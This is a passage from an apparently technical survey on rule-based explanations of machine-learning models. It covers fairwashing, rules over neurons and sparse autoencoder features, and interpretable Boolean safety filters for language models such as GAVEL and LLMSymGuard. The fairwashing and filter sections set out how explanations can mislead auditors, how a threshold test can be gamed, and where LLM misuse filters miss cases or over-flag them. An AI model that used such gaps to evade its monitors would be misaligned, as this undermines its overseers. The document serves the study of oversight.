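An explanation can also disagree with the classifier more often for some groups of people than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found significant fidelity gaps between groups, both for explanations of single decisions and for explanations of the whole model. The gaps were generally largest in a data set with five racial groups. Part of this may be due to chance, because scores for smaller groups are noisier and the largest of several noisy gaps tends to be large.

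### Fairwashing

A company can deliberately exploit uneven disagreement to make a discriminatory model look fair. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how to do this with rule lists. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions. Their algorithm, LaundryML, searches for rule lists that minimise

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

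A higher β puts more weight on looking fair. For each setting, the algorithm produces 50 rule lists, and the company can show an auditor whichever suits it best.

The target models were random forests. On the Adult income data, the forest's rates of positive decisions for men and women differed by 13 percentage points. The best rule list had a gap of 5.8 points and a fidelity of 90.8%. On the COMPAS rearrest data, the gap between racial groups was 17 points in the forest and 8 in the rule list, but fidelity was only 74.8%, which might make an auditor suspicious. Aïvodji and colleagues also ranked the features by influence, and gender was second in the income forest but last in the rule list. An auditor could notice this difference by testing both models, but not by reading only the rules.

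Rules with high fidelity can still hide a gap between how a model treats two groups. Rules can change the gap by d while disagreeing with the model on as little as d times the smaller group's share of the inputs. If a third of the people are women, rules could lower the gap from 13 points to 5.8 by disagreeing with the model on only 2.4% of people. If the smaller group makes up 10% of people, rules with 98% fidelity could hide a gap of 20 points. This is a theoretical limit, and short rules may not be able to pick out the right people so precisely.

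In the 2019 experiments, fidelity was slightly lower for people outside the group that the rules were built to convince, which suggested a way to detect fairwashing. But Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that the difference was usually too small to be useful. They tested logistic regressions (simple weighted-sum models) as explanations on four data sets. Explanations at most half as unfair as the target model still had fidelity above 92% on income, 96% on marketing, 81% on rearrest and 90% on credit default. These scores were close to those of explanations fitted without a fairness constraint. The explanations also worked for other models. One that matched a neural network on 95% of cases matched three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%.

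Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, look at per-class agreement within each group instead. For each group, let T be the share of the model's positive decisions that the explanation also makes positive, and F the share of its negative decisions that the explanation makes positive. If T and F are the same for both groups, then

gap in the explanation = (T − F) × gap in the model

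An imperfect explanation makes the model look fairer even if nobody designed it to mislead. Suppose the model accepts 50% of one group and 30% of the other, and in both groups the explanation accepts 90% of the people the model accepts and 10% of those it rejects. The explanation then accepts 50% and 34%, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 16. Fairwashing usually shrinks the gap further by making one or both of these rates differ between the groups. Shamsabadi and colleagues measure this difference and flag possible fairwashing if it exceeds a threshold.

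A company that knows about the test can stay just below the threshold. On the COMPAS data, one model had a gap of 21.4 points. With a threshold of 0.2, the company could hide the whole gap and still pass the test, but with a threshold of 0.1, it had to show a gap of at least 10.7 points. A lower threshold leaves less room for cheating but wrongly flags more honest explanations.

This test also assumes that the auditor sees the model's real decisions. *Mitigating fairwashing using Two-Source Audits* (2023) considers companies that manipulate their answers to an auditor's queries. The auditor can compare these answers with decisions collected from the company's platform, but this works only if the auditor knows how closely the two sources should match. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) concludes that manipulation limits what any method of explaining a model after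 training can guarantee, although audits based on such explanations can still be useful.

### Rules that leave out what the model uses

Fairwashed rules change some of the model's decisions, but rules can also keep nearly all the decisions and give different reasons for them. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this with a classifier for bail decisions. They asked 47 law students which features such a classifier should use. The students most wanted it to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates, and they all objected to race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that used race and gender but neither of the two features the students preferred. This classifier was itself a set of rules, so the students could read and judge it directly.

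They also made three rule-based explanations of this classifier. Each of 41 students saw either the classifier or one of the explanations and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
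| Explanation 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The three explanations differed by less than two points in fidelity, but the share of students who trusted the same classifier ranged from 10% to 88%. Students trusted it when the explanation left out race and gender, even though Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations. Each percentage comes from about ten people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

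Such explanations are possible because other features can stand in for race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even an explanation with 100% fidelity can mislead in this way. In their example, two features always have the same value in the data. The model uses the forbidden one and the explanation uses the permitted one, so they always agree, and ordinary test data can't reveal that they use different features.

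Inputs in which the two features differ would reveal that the rule set and the classifier rely on different ones. If the features were independent and each had an even chance of being positive or negative, fidelity in this example would fall from 100% to 50%. An auditor with access to a model can run a similar test by changing only a person's recorded race and checking whether the decision changes. Unrealistic inputs are useful here because the test is meant to show which features the model uses, not how it treats typical people.

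Letting people question the model may also help. When six other students could ask for explanations of how the classifier treated people of different races or genders, only one trusted it.

Explanations can differ in this way even if nobody intends to mislead. Burger fitted local surrogates to a random forest on the income data, generating the nearby inputs in several ways. Shuffling the feature values among these inputs changed the surrogate's top-ranked feature in 20.4% of cases but barely changed its average disagreement with the forest.

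Bonasera and Carrizosa use external fidelity to mean that the rules and the model agree in their outputs, and internal fidelity to mean that they agree in how the decisions are made. One way to check internal fidelity is to compare each feature's importance in the rules with its importance in the model. People are poor judges of internal fidelity because, as Dembinsky and colleagues point out, someone who sees a surprising explanation cannot tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault, and a plausible explanation may still be wrong.

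### What a fidelity report should state

Burger recommends stating the intended inputs first, testing on data not used for fitting, and reporting the results separately instead of combining them into one score. A report on the rule "flag if the account is new" for 20,000 payments could contain the following.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 20,000 payments chosen at random from last month, none of them used to find the rule |
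| Size of the rule set | One rule with one literal |
| Fidelity, with a confidence interval | 99.6% (99.50% to 99.68%) |
| Fidelity of the best constant answer | 96.4%, for "never flag" |
| Agreement on each class | All 720 payments that the model flagged, and 19,200 of the other 19,280 |
| Where the disagreements fall | 80 payments, all from new accounts with domestic cards |
| Inputs that the rules leave undecided | None |
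| Fidelity on other relevant inputs | 85% after the advertising campaign |
| Candidates tried | 50 rules, compared on separate data |
| Effect of changing one feature alone | For new accounts, the card's country always changes the model's decision and never changes the rule's |

The last row would matter most to an auditor because it shows that the model relies on a feature the rule leaves out, even though the rule has 99.6% fidelity.

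## How well do logical rules describe features inside a network?

One way to find out what a network relies on is to write a rule for when each hidden unit switches on. These rules may also be much simpler than rules for the whole network. For example, a single rule set for the parity of 20 features needs 524,288 terms, but 19 small parts can compute it in stages. Each part takes two features or earlier results and checks whether exactly one is true. This requires only two terms per part, for a total of 38. Only experiments can show whether trained networks divide up this neatly.

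### Rules for single neurons

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, describe each neuron with an m-of-n rule over the neurons that feed it. They turn every neuron into a yes/no feature with a cut-off, order the inputs by the size of their weights, and try "at least m of the first n" for every m and n. The method keeps the rule that minimises

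error + β × complexity

where complexity is the length of the rule's shortest DNF, on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1. A higher β gives shorter rules.

For one first-layer neuron in a network that classifies pictures of clothing, raising β gave a 5-of-13 rule, then a 3-of-4 rule, then a single literal. Written as DNFs, these have 1,287 terms, four terms and one. The four-term rule makes only 1.7 times as many errors as the longest one, and the single literal about five times as many. (The paper prints the errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%. They are probably fractions, meaning 2.5%, 4.3% and 13%, because the paper also gives an error of 0.013% for a final layer whose rules have 98.7% accuracy in its table.)

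The final layer, which picks the class, was usually easy to describe with rules. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, the most accurate rules matched this layer 99.6% of the time, but their complexity of 0.7 corresponds to a DNF with around 10^27 literals. With a mild penalty on complexity, the rules shrank to a few hundred literals, about the length of a 3-of-9 rule written as a DNF, and still matched 98.7% of the time. Always answering "not this digit" would be right about 90% of the time.

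The hidden layers were much harder to describe with rules. In the layer just before the final one, Odense and d'Avila Garcez often found no rule that was both simple and accurate, and allowing more complex rules did not remove the errors. They suggest that many inputs are individually too weak to be included in a rule but have a large effect together. An m-of-n rule handles such inputs badly because it reduces each one to yes or no and weights them all equally.

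They also report that the final-layer rules correctly classified 376 of 1,000 images that had been altered to fool the network, while the network got all 1,000 wrong. They present this as a possible defence, but it also means the rules disagreed with the network on at least 376 of these images.

### Formulas over human concepts

A rule over other neurons is hard to read unless somebody knows what those neurons respond to. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) write rules over named concepts instead. They studied 512 units in a network that recognises scenes, using images in which each pixel carries labels such as "water" or "blue". They counted a unit as on at the 0.5% of pixels where its activation is highest. They then searched for a formula, built with AND, OR and NOT, that closely matches those pixels. For one unit, the search found (water OR river) AND NOT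 blue.

Mu and Andreas score a formula by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels where the unit and the formula are both on, divided by the number where at least one of them is. They don't use the share of pixels on which the two agree, because the formula "never on" would agree with any unit on 99.5% of pixels. The mean IoU rises from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, and gains little after that. If the unit and the formula cover equally many pixels, an IoU of 0.099 means that the formula misses about 82% of the pixels where the unit is on.

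A longer formula describes unit 106 better than any single concept. The best single concept, "bullring", has an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula, which includes eight kinds of sports venue and excludes football fields and railings, raises the IoU to 0.17. Written as a DNF, this formula has eight terms of three literals each, which is short enough to use in a rule set.

Part of the gap probably exists because the data set lacks labels for some concepts. Another unit matches "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which makes sense because all three have vertical rails, but the data set has no label for rails. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

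A poor search also explains some of it. With 1,105 concepts, there are about 12 billion ways to build a formula from three of them, and Mu and Andreas kept only the ten best candidates at each step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents a method that is guaranteed to find the best formula, under the usual restrictions on its form. When concepts overlapped, 10% to 40% of the formulas from the older kind of search were not the best.

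Mu and Andreas also studied a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and found that scores were still rising as formulas grew past 30 concepts. Some of the short formulas revealed crude shortcuts. For example, one neuron made the network more likely to answer "contradiction" when the first sentence mentioned a man and the second did not. The better a formula described a neuron, the less accurate the network tended to be when that neuron was active.

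But a formula can have a high IoU and still be uninformative. The formula for one neuron in this network scores 0.586. It requires a noun in the first sentence and excludes the words "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the second, which is true of nearly every pair of sentences. A formula that is always true has an IoU equal to the share of inputs that activate the neuron, so here it would probably score almost as well.

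### Features instead of neurons

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic, and they are common in language models too. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find better units. As *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, a sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts the activations x at some point in a model into a longer list of numbers h, then tries to rebuild x from h. Training minimises

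‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |h_j|

where x̂ is the rebuilt version. The second part of the formula penalises activity, so nearly all the entries of h are zero for any given input. Each entry is a feature, and it becomes a binary feature if we ask only whether it is above zero. According to *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), researchers interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, or by changing it and observing the effect.

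These features are cleaner than neurons, but they are not fixed parts of the model. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several autoencoders on the same activations with different random starting values. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no close match in another run. Most of these mismatches arose because each run split up one dominant direction in the activations differently. Handling that direction separately raised the share of top features that recur to between 73% and 99.5%, depending on the model. Across all features, however, only 44% to 68% recurred. A rule may therefore describe a feature that another training run would not produce, which matters for filters built on such features.

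Features can also have exceptions. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" does not activate because a more specific one, such as "algebra", is active. An accurate rule for the "math" feature would then have to include "and not algebra".

### From attention scores to rules

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) derive rules for such features from a model's weights. They use GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. An attention head carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. It assigns each position an attention weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs a weighted average of the information at those positions.

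Friedman and colleagues describe both the head's input and its output with sparse autoencoder features. If f_k(i) is the activity of input feature k at position i, then the activity of an output feature at position t depends on the sum

Σ_i Σ_k attention(t, i) × f_k(i) × value(k)

where value(k) measures how strongly feature k promotes the output feature. The attention share is itself proportional to

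exp( Σ_q Σ_k f_q(t) × f_k(i) × attn(q, k) )

where attn(q, k) measures how strongly feature q at the current position draws attention to feature k at another. Both scores come straight from the weights. The head's behaviour thus reduces to pairs of features, and Friedman and colleagues read three kinds of rule from them.

- A skip-gram rule applies when k has a high value score and q draws attention to it. One feature switches on at "then" if "If" came earlier.
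- An absence rule applies when a distractor feature draws attention away from k and doesn't promote the output. One feature switches on at "com" after "://", as in a web address, unless "twitter" also appears.
- A counting rule applies when the outcome depends on how often something occurs. One feature tends to be more active when the word "games" has appeared several times.

The scores for the web-address feature show how a distractor works. The value score is 0.119 for "://" and −0.007 for "twitter", so "twitter" barely lowers the feature directly. Suppose "://" gets 80% of the attention when "twitter" is absent, but only 30% when "twitter" is present and takes 60%. With both input features at strength 1, the sum falls from 0.095 to 0.032, almost entirely because "://" has lost attention. The feature may still be weakly on, so the rule "unless twitter appears" simplifies a gradual effect.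 Friedman and colleagues found that inserting more copies of a distractor further reduced the activity of first-layer features.

The 24,576 input features form about 600 million possible pairs, so Friedman and colleagues consider only 10,000 for each output feature. They take the 100 features with the highest value scores and, for each of these, the 100 features that draw the most attention to it. They rank the pairs either by multiplying the two scores or by measuring each pair's effect on a small set of examples. The rule set predicts that the output feature is active if any of the top pairs is present.

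The test covered 100 features from each head, using equal numbers of text prefixes that strongly activate the feature and random ones that don't. Most features could be described well with around 100 skip-gram rules, although the paper sets no cut-off for "well". Ranking by measured effect found more of the active cases with fewer rules, but at lower precision. Features in later layers needed more rules and still had lower scores, which may be partly due to the input features.

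Absence rules are common, but the paper gives several figures for them. For the first layer, the abstract reports them in over a fourth of features, and the introduction reports them in over a third of skip-gram features. The results section reports them in a majority of skip-gram features, apparently over all layers, and the share grows in later ones. These are rough estimates, because the researchers checked only the top pair for each feature. Between 5% and 25% of the examples with a skip-gram pattern also contained the distractor. If distractors always switched the feature off, a rule that ignored them would be wrong on those examples.

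### Which of these rules fit a short DNF

Skip-gram rules are easy to write as a DNF. A rule that requires "if" earlier in the text and "then" at the current position is a term with two literals, so 100 such rules make a DNF of size 100 and width 2. An absence rule adds a negated literal for each distractor, which makes the terms longer but doesn't increase their number.

| Rule | Example | As a DNF |
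|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | "If" earlier, "then" now | One term of two literals |
| Absence | "://" earlier, "com" now, no "twitter" | One term of three literals |
| Counting | "games" at least three times in 64 tokens | 41,664 terms of three literals |

Counting rules need the largest DNFs because, as with majority, there must be a term for each choice of positions. Friedman and colleagues found only a few counting rules and did not measure how common they are. But attention adds up all the pairs at once, so even a skip-gram can depend on a balance of evidence. For example, "If" might count for less when it is far from "then".

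The short DNFs also depend on what their literals mean. In the first layer, input features correspond roughly to tokens, so anyone can check them against the text. In later layers, the input features must themselves be described by rules. If each feature's rule consists of 100 pairs of tokens, substituting these rules into a DNF of 100 feature pairs gives 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, terms of four literals before any simplification. One more layer would give 10^14 terms. These counts leave out the feed-forward layers between the attention layers, for which Friedman and colleagues extract no rules.

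### What a balanced test hides

Most features are rarely active in ordinary text. Friedman and colleagues accepted features active in as few as 100 of 50,000 sequences, but in their test, half of the prefixes activate the feature. Suppose a rule set detects 90% of the active cases and wrongly flags 5% of the inactive ones. On a balanced test, its precision is 95%, meaning that 95% of the cases it flags are active. If the feature is active at one token in a thousand, precision falls to 1.8% on ordinary text.

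The test is too small to rule this out for any single feature. The main text describes 100 active and 100 inactive prefixes, split into two sets, while the appendix describes 150 of each, split into three. Either way, 50 inactive prefixes remain for the final evaluation. Even if the rules gave no false alarms on these, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5.8%. A rule set that never fires gets a precision of 1 by convention, which inflates the average precision of short rule sets.

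The choice of prefixes makes the task even easier. The active prefixes are the ones that activate the feature most strongly, and the inactive ones are chosen at random, so they seldom include near misses such as a Twitter address for the web-address feature. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their test therefore favours recall over precision.

Near misses can completely change the interpretation of a feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested features that seemed to detect reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, between 45% and 90% of these features switched on when the researchers inserted a few associated tokens into text without reasoning. A short rule about tokens probably describes such a feature better than the word "reasoning" does. For the remaining features, a language model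 helped find text without reasoning that switched them on and paraphrases of reasoning that switched them off.

### Rules that start from the middle of the network

Rewriting the rules for every layer in terms of input features quickly becomes unmanageable, so *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes the final decision with rules over the neurons of one chosen layer. For each class, it finds the neurons that best separate that class from the others and gives each neuron a cut-off between on and off. Every combination of on and off neurons that occurs in the class becomes a term in a DNF, which a decision tree learner then shortens.

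They applied this to DistilBERT, a six-layer transformer with 66 million parameters, trained to classify tweets as anger, joy, optimism or sadness. Its accuracy is 80.59%.

| Layer | Accuracy of the rules | Terms for all four emotions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.92% | 240 |
| 2 | 43.70% | 226 |
| 3 | 62.84% | 280 |
| 4 | 66.92% | 245 |
| 5 | 78.89% | 149 |
| 6 | 80.58% | 114 |

The rules for the last layer are the shortest and most accurate. Their terms average about five literals and rarely contain a negation. But nearly all of the model's computation happens before that layer, so these rules describe only the last step, much like the final-layer rules for digits. Although the rules match the model's accuracy, the two could disagree on up to 39% of tweets.

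Geng and colleagues interpret the neurons by masking words and checking which ones switch a rule off. For sadness, the top rule in the first layer depends mostly on words such as "the" and "of", while the top rule in the last layer depends on "sad", "lost" and "depression". The words found this way identify sad tweets with an F1 of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for a standard emotion dictionary. The score still suggests that a list of words misses much of what the rules capture.

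An earlier version of the paper has a similar problem with images. For ResNet50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the rules used about 236 terms per class and had 71.27% accuracy, compared with the network's 76.13%. With its neurons labelled in words, one rule for the English springer, a breed of dog, became "nose AND ears AND legs". The rule covered all 892 springer images tested, but those words fit almost any dog, even though the neurons they label may well be specific to springers.

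### Patterns for a larger language model

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses a purpose-built pattern language to describe features of GPT-2 small and of Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. A pattern can match an exact string, any form of a word, or any member of a category such as colours. Patterns can be combined in sequence, offered as alternatives, or restricted to a context. For example, a feature for times of day is described as "a time, followed by p.m."

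These patterns scored about as well as descriptions in plain English and were much shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 139 for one of the English methods. In a study with 24 AI experts, participants wrote phrases that should activate a feature and one near miss that should not. They did as well or better with the patterns for nine of the 12 features. As with attention rules, later layers needed longer and more abstract patterns. When a feature responded to many unrelated things, its pattern was often an incoherent list.

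The rules are short partly because the literals contain the difficult judgements. Even a yes/no property such as "is a colour" requires a decision about what counts, and in these experiments another language model made that decision. The rule language also has no way to write "not", so it cannot express an absence rule. Boggust and colleagues designed it by studying what thousands of features respond to, and such examples rarely show what would have switched a feature off.

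## What do these limits mean for interpretable safety filters?

A safety filter checks what people ask a language model, or what the model writes back, and stops text that breaks a policy. Most filters are neural classifiers. Some researchers have instead built filters from Boolean rules over features inside the language model, so that the service's operator can see why the filter stopped a conversation and change the rule responsible.

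In two of these filters, GAVEL and LLMSymGuard, researchers chose the rules instead of extracting them from a target model. They score the rules against labels because there is no fidelity to measure. The limits on what short rules can express still apply.

### GAVEL

In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) took the idea from cybersecurity, where defenders share rules for recognising attacks. Their filter has nine rules, and its features are 23 concepts, such as "threaten", "taxation" and "payment tools". Seven are instructions to the user: buy, click, download, go somewhere, grant access, provide information, or send something.

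| Misuse | Rule | Terms as a DNF |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Create content AND (click OR provide information OR personal information) | 3 |
| SQL injection (an attack on databases) | Write a database query AND incorrect query syntax | 1 |
| Reinforcing delusions | Conspiratorial AND (emotional engagement OR posing as human OR sycophancy) | 3 |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | Create content AND LGBTQ topic AND (threaten OR hate speech) | 2 |
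| Election propaganda | Create content AND electoral politics | 1 |
| Racist content | Create content AND ethnic or racial topic AND (threaten OR hate speech) | 2 |
| Tax scam | Threaten AND taxation | 1 |
| Romance scam | Emotional engagement AND (any of the seven instructions OR payment tools) AND (build trust OR posing as human) | 16 |
| Shopping scam | Personal information AND payment tools AND any of the seven instructions | 7 |

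Written as a single DNF, the whole filter has 36 terms with at most three literals each, so anyone can read it. The work of recognising the concepts falls to a neural network, which Rozenfeld and colleagues built as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 wrote a few hundred short texts expressing each concept, such as threats.
2. The language model under supervision revised each text, with an instruction to think about the concept while doing so. The researchers recorded the output of its attention layers.
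3. They trained a small recurrent network to recognise the 23 concepts from these recordings, five tokens at a time.
4. In a live conversation, a concept counts as present once the network has detected it anywhere. A rule fires when the concepts it needs have all appeared.

The experiments typically applied each rule to the whole conversation, although the framework allows shorter windows, so the concepts in a rule don't have to occur together. For example, a threat in a story and a later question about tax returns would satisfy the tax-scam rule. Detection errors also add up over a conversation. If a detector wrongly activates on one segment in 10,000, it will do so at least once in about 4% of 2,000-token conversations.

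### How well GAVEL works

The main test used Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. For each kind of misuse, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 conversations, 50 of which were used to set the detection thresholds. It also wrote 500 harmless conversations on related topics, such as questions about the history of an ethnic group.

GAVEL scored 0.96 on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of misuse caught and the share of harmless conversations let through. Llama Guard 4, a general-purpose filter from Meta, scored 0.93. A neural classifier that learned the nine kinds of misuse directly from the model's activations scored 0.92. The other methods in the main comparison scored between 0.55 and 0.87.

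Most of GAVEL's lead over the direct classifier comes from phishing (0.97 against 0.82) and elections (0.98 against 0.75). The two are nearly level across the other seven categories, and the direct classifier does better on SQL injection and tax scams. So the rules seem to reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all, on these data, but they don't improve it in every category.

Rozenfeld and colleagues also ran the filters on 1,000 ordinary conversations from two public collections. GAVEL wrongly flagged 8.8% of those from UltraChat and 0.8% of those from DialogSum, while the direct classifier flagged 3% and 0%. GAVEL raises fewer false alarms than the classifier on harmless conversations about sensitive topics, but more on everyday ones. If 8.8% were wrongly flagged, a service with a million ordinary conversations a day would stop 88,000 of them. Nearly all its flags would be false, because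 real misuse is rare.

The high scores on misuse also need some caution, because the researchers generated the test conversations for the same nine categories that their rules describe. GPT-4.1 wrote both the conversations and the concept detectors' training texts, so the detectors may partly be responding to how GPT-4.1 writes a threat or a scam. With 100 test conversations per category, even a perfect score is compatible with a true miss rate of 3.6%.

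The false-alarm rates are not very stable either. For shopping scams, GAVEL's rate is 0% in the main results, 4% in a comparison with GPT-4, and 14% in an experiment that tests which activations to use.

Some evidence comes from data that the researchers did not generate. They gave an automatic tool descriptions of three public data sets, and it produced new concepts and rules without manual tuning. These caught 76% of requests for phishing advice, 97% of politically risky texts, 91% of one kind of hate speech, and 98% of another. But a rule that flags everything would have caught 100%, and the paper does not report the false alarm rate for this test.

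### LLMSymGuard

Aswal and Hudelot (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find the concepts for their filter, *LLMSymGuard* (also known as ConceptGuard), rather than choosing them in advance. They trained the autoencoder on the first layer of a language model with one billion parameters, using 1,500 harmful prompts, and then sorted its features. Of the 8,192 features, 7,719 were hardly ever active, and 339 responded mainly to punctuation, common words or boilerplate. The filter uses the remaining 134, which responded to meaningful words.

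A feature counts as active on a token when its value is far enough above its average. Aswal and Hudelot tested several rules on 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, all of which GPT-4.1 had rephrased as indirect questions. The last two rows show a separate filter and the language model's own refusals.

| Rule or filter | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 134 features active somewhere in the prompt | 0% | 0% |
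| Any feature active | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| At least 8 activations in the prompt | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| At least 10 activations in the prompt | 70.0% | 23.6% |
| At least 8 features active on one token | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, one billion parameters | 39.2% | 0% |
| The model's own refusals | 21.6% | 1.6% |

(The paper describes the third and fourth rules differently but prints the same formula for both. The third may have been meant to count each feature only once.)

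The OR rule is the easiest to write as a DNF, with 134 terms of one literal each, but it blocks nearly everything. If each feature were wrongly active on 1.8% of harmless prompts, independently of the others, at least one of the 134 would be active on 91% of harmless prompts. The AND rule blocks nothing because no prompt activates every feature. Only the counting rules are useful, and the best of them requires eight features to be active on the same token.

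That rule takes one line to state, but as a DNF it needs a term for every choice of eight features from 134:

C(134, 8) ≈ 2.1 trillion terms per token

As with a majority vote, none of these terms is redundant. A decision diagram that keeps a running count needs only 8 × 127 = 1,016 nodes per token. For a prompt of 30 tokens, we can link 30 such diagrams, so that a "no" on one token leads to the next token's diagram. This takes 30,480 nodes, while the DNF has about 62.5 trillion terms.

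A filter that stops one harmless question in five would still be unusable for most services. The real figures may be worse, because the researchers searched for the best thresholds, apparently on the same 500 prompts they used for testing. The autoencoder was also trained only on harmful prompts, so its training did not favour features that separate them from harmless ones.

The filter's explanations are also weak. It can justify a decision by listing the eight or more features that were active on a token, but each of the 134 features responds strongly to several categories of harm, and 131 of them respond to the very broad category "Illegal and Dangerous Activities". Anyone can check how many features were active, but it is hard to tell what that number means for a particular prompt. GAVEL's explanations are easier to interpret because a person can read the text and judge whether it contains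 a threat.

### Exceptions

GAVEL's rule language includes NOT, but none of its nine rules uses it, and neither do LLMSymGuard's. Both filters are therefore monotone, meaning that detecting another concept can cause a flag but never remove one, so their rules cannot express exceptions. Suppose a newspaper asks for an article that warns readers about tax scams and quotes a typical threat. If the detectors recognise both the threat and the topic, the tax-scam rule fires, and detecting other concepts cannot stop it. An operator could train a detector for "not a warning" and add it to the rule, but then the neural network would be handling the exception, not the rule's logic.

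Real policies often contain exceptions. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark built from the public policies of online platforms, contains 93 basic rules and 92 relations between rules. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how such relations affect language models that read a policy and list the rules a conversation breaks. When each rule stood alone, the best model, GPT-5.5, gave exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases. With exceptions and conditional requirements, it did so in only 35.3%. The test is severe because each policy has about 20 rules. A model that judged 97% of rules correctly, with independent errors, would get the whole list right only about 54% of the time.

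Adding exceptions to a DNF can make it much longer. Suppose GAVEL had five exceptions, each of which applies when two further concepts are both present, such as "fiction" and "no practical detail". A term of the DNF then has to rule out all five exceptions, and there are two ways to rule out each one, because either of its concepts may be absent. Every original term becomes 2^5 = 32 terms, which makes 1,152 in total. A rule list puts the exceptions first and needs only 42 rules:

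1. If an exception applies, allow. (Five rules.)
2. If one of the original terms holds, flag. (36 rules.)
3. Otherwise, allow.

Exceptions also create a new way for the filter to fail. If the detector for an exception wrongly activates on 5% of harmful conversations, the filter lets those through even when every other detector is right. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids part of this problem because its rules can refuse a request or cut off an answer but can never grant permission or cancel another rule. Adding a rule can therefore only make the policy stricter, which makes changes easier to check. However, an operator cannot add an exception as a separate rule and has to build it into the condition of every rule it affects.

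The "despite" clauses in GloVE, the extraction method for Llama Guard and Granite Guardian, look like exceptions but do something else. Gajcin and colleagues give the example of a question about building a weapon in the video game Minecraft, which a filter might call harmful because of the weapon despite the game. A GloVE rule of this kind applies only if the harmful concept and at least one of the "despite" concepts are present. As a formula, it is

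weapon AND (video game OR another mitigating context)

which contains no negation. The clause records a mitigating fact that failed to change the filter's decision. This can show an operator where an exception is missing, but the rule itself doesn't contain one.

Some methods can extract real exceptions from image classifiers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes NeSyFOLD, which learns rules with defaults and exceptions from the last convolutional layer of a trained network. One example rule classifies a picture as a bedroom if it shows a bed and a pillow but no sink.

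Another reason negation is risky in safety rules is that an inactive feature is hard to interpret. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, found that features that a model's refusals depend on can be suppressed on harmful requests, so an inactive feature is weak evidence that a request is harmless.

### Readable rules over neural detectors

GAVEL's rule for racist content includes the concept "spreading hate speech", so the detector for that concept makes most of the decision. Other concepts require similar judgements. "Build trust", for example, is defined as an attempt to create false credibility, so a detector has to decide what is false. A reader can therefore understand the rule completely and still not know why the filter treated a particular sentence as hate speech.

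No rule over these 23 concepts can separate two texts that activate the same ones. For example, a historian's article that quotes racist propaganda might activate the same concepts as a new piece of propaganda.

The more concepts a rule requires, the more cases it misses because of detector errors. If each detector finds its concept 95% of the time, independently of the others, a rule that needs two concepts catches about 90% of cases and one that needs three catches about 86%. Combining concepts should also reduce false alarms, because several detectors have to be wrong at once, but this protection is weaker on related topics. In a harmless conversation about taxes, "taxation" is present, so one mistake by the threat detector is enough to trigger the tax-scam rule.

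Rozenfeld and colleagues defend Boolean rules against the objection that they are too rigid for abstract behaviour. They argue that safety-critical settings need exact definitions of a violation that people can audit, and that explicit rules are easy to share, adapt and revise. When a rule fires, GAVEL can show which concepts it found and at which tokens. The system of Zhang, Ruan and colleagues records the rule, score, threshold and policy version behind every refusal, so an operator can find a troublesome rule and switch it off.

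The rules themselves are easy to change. If an operator considers the elections rule too broad because it would flag a neutral guide to postal voting, they can delete it in seconds without any training. With a neural classifier, they would have to collect examples and retrain, which could also change other decisions. But rules are only this easy to change when the necessary concepts already exist. A rule about medical advice needs a detector for medical topics, which GAVEL's original 23 concepts don't include, so someone would have to create and test one.

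Auditing the rules also requires auditing the detectors. For each concept, this means measuring how often the detector is right on human-labeled texts that include near misses. GAVEL mostly reports results for whole rules, so an operator who wants to reuse the "threaten" detector in a new rule can't tell from those results how reliable it will be there.

### Inputs chosen to cause errors

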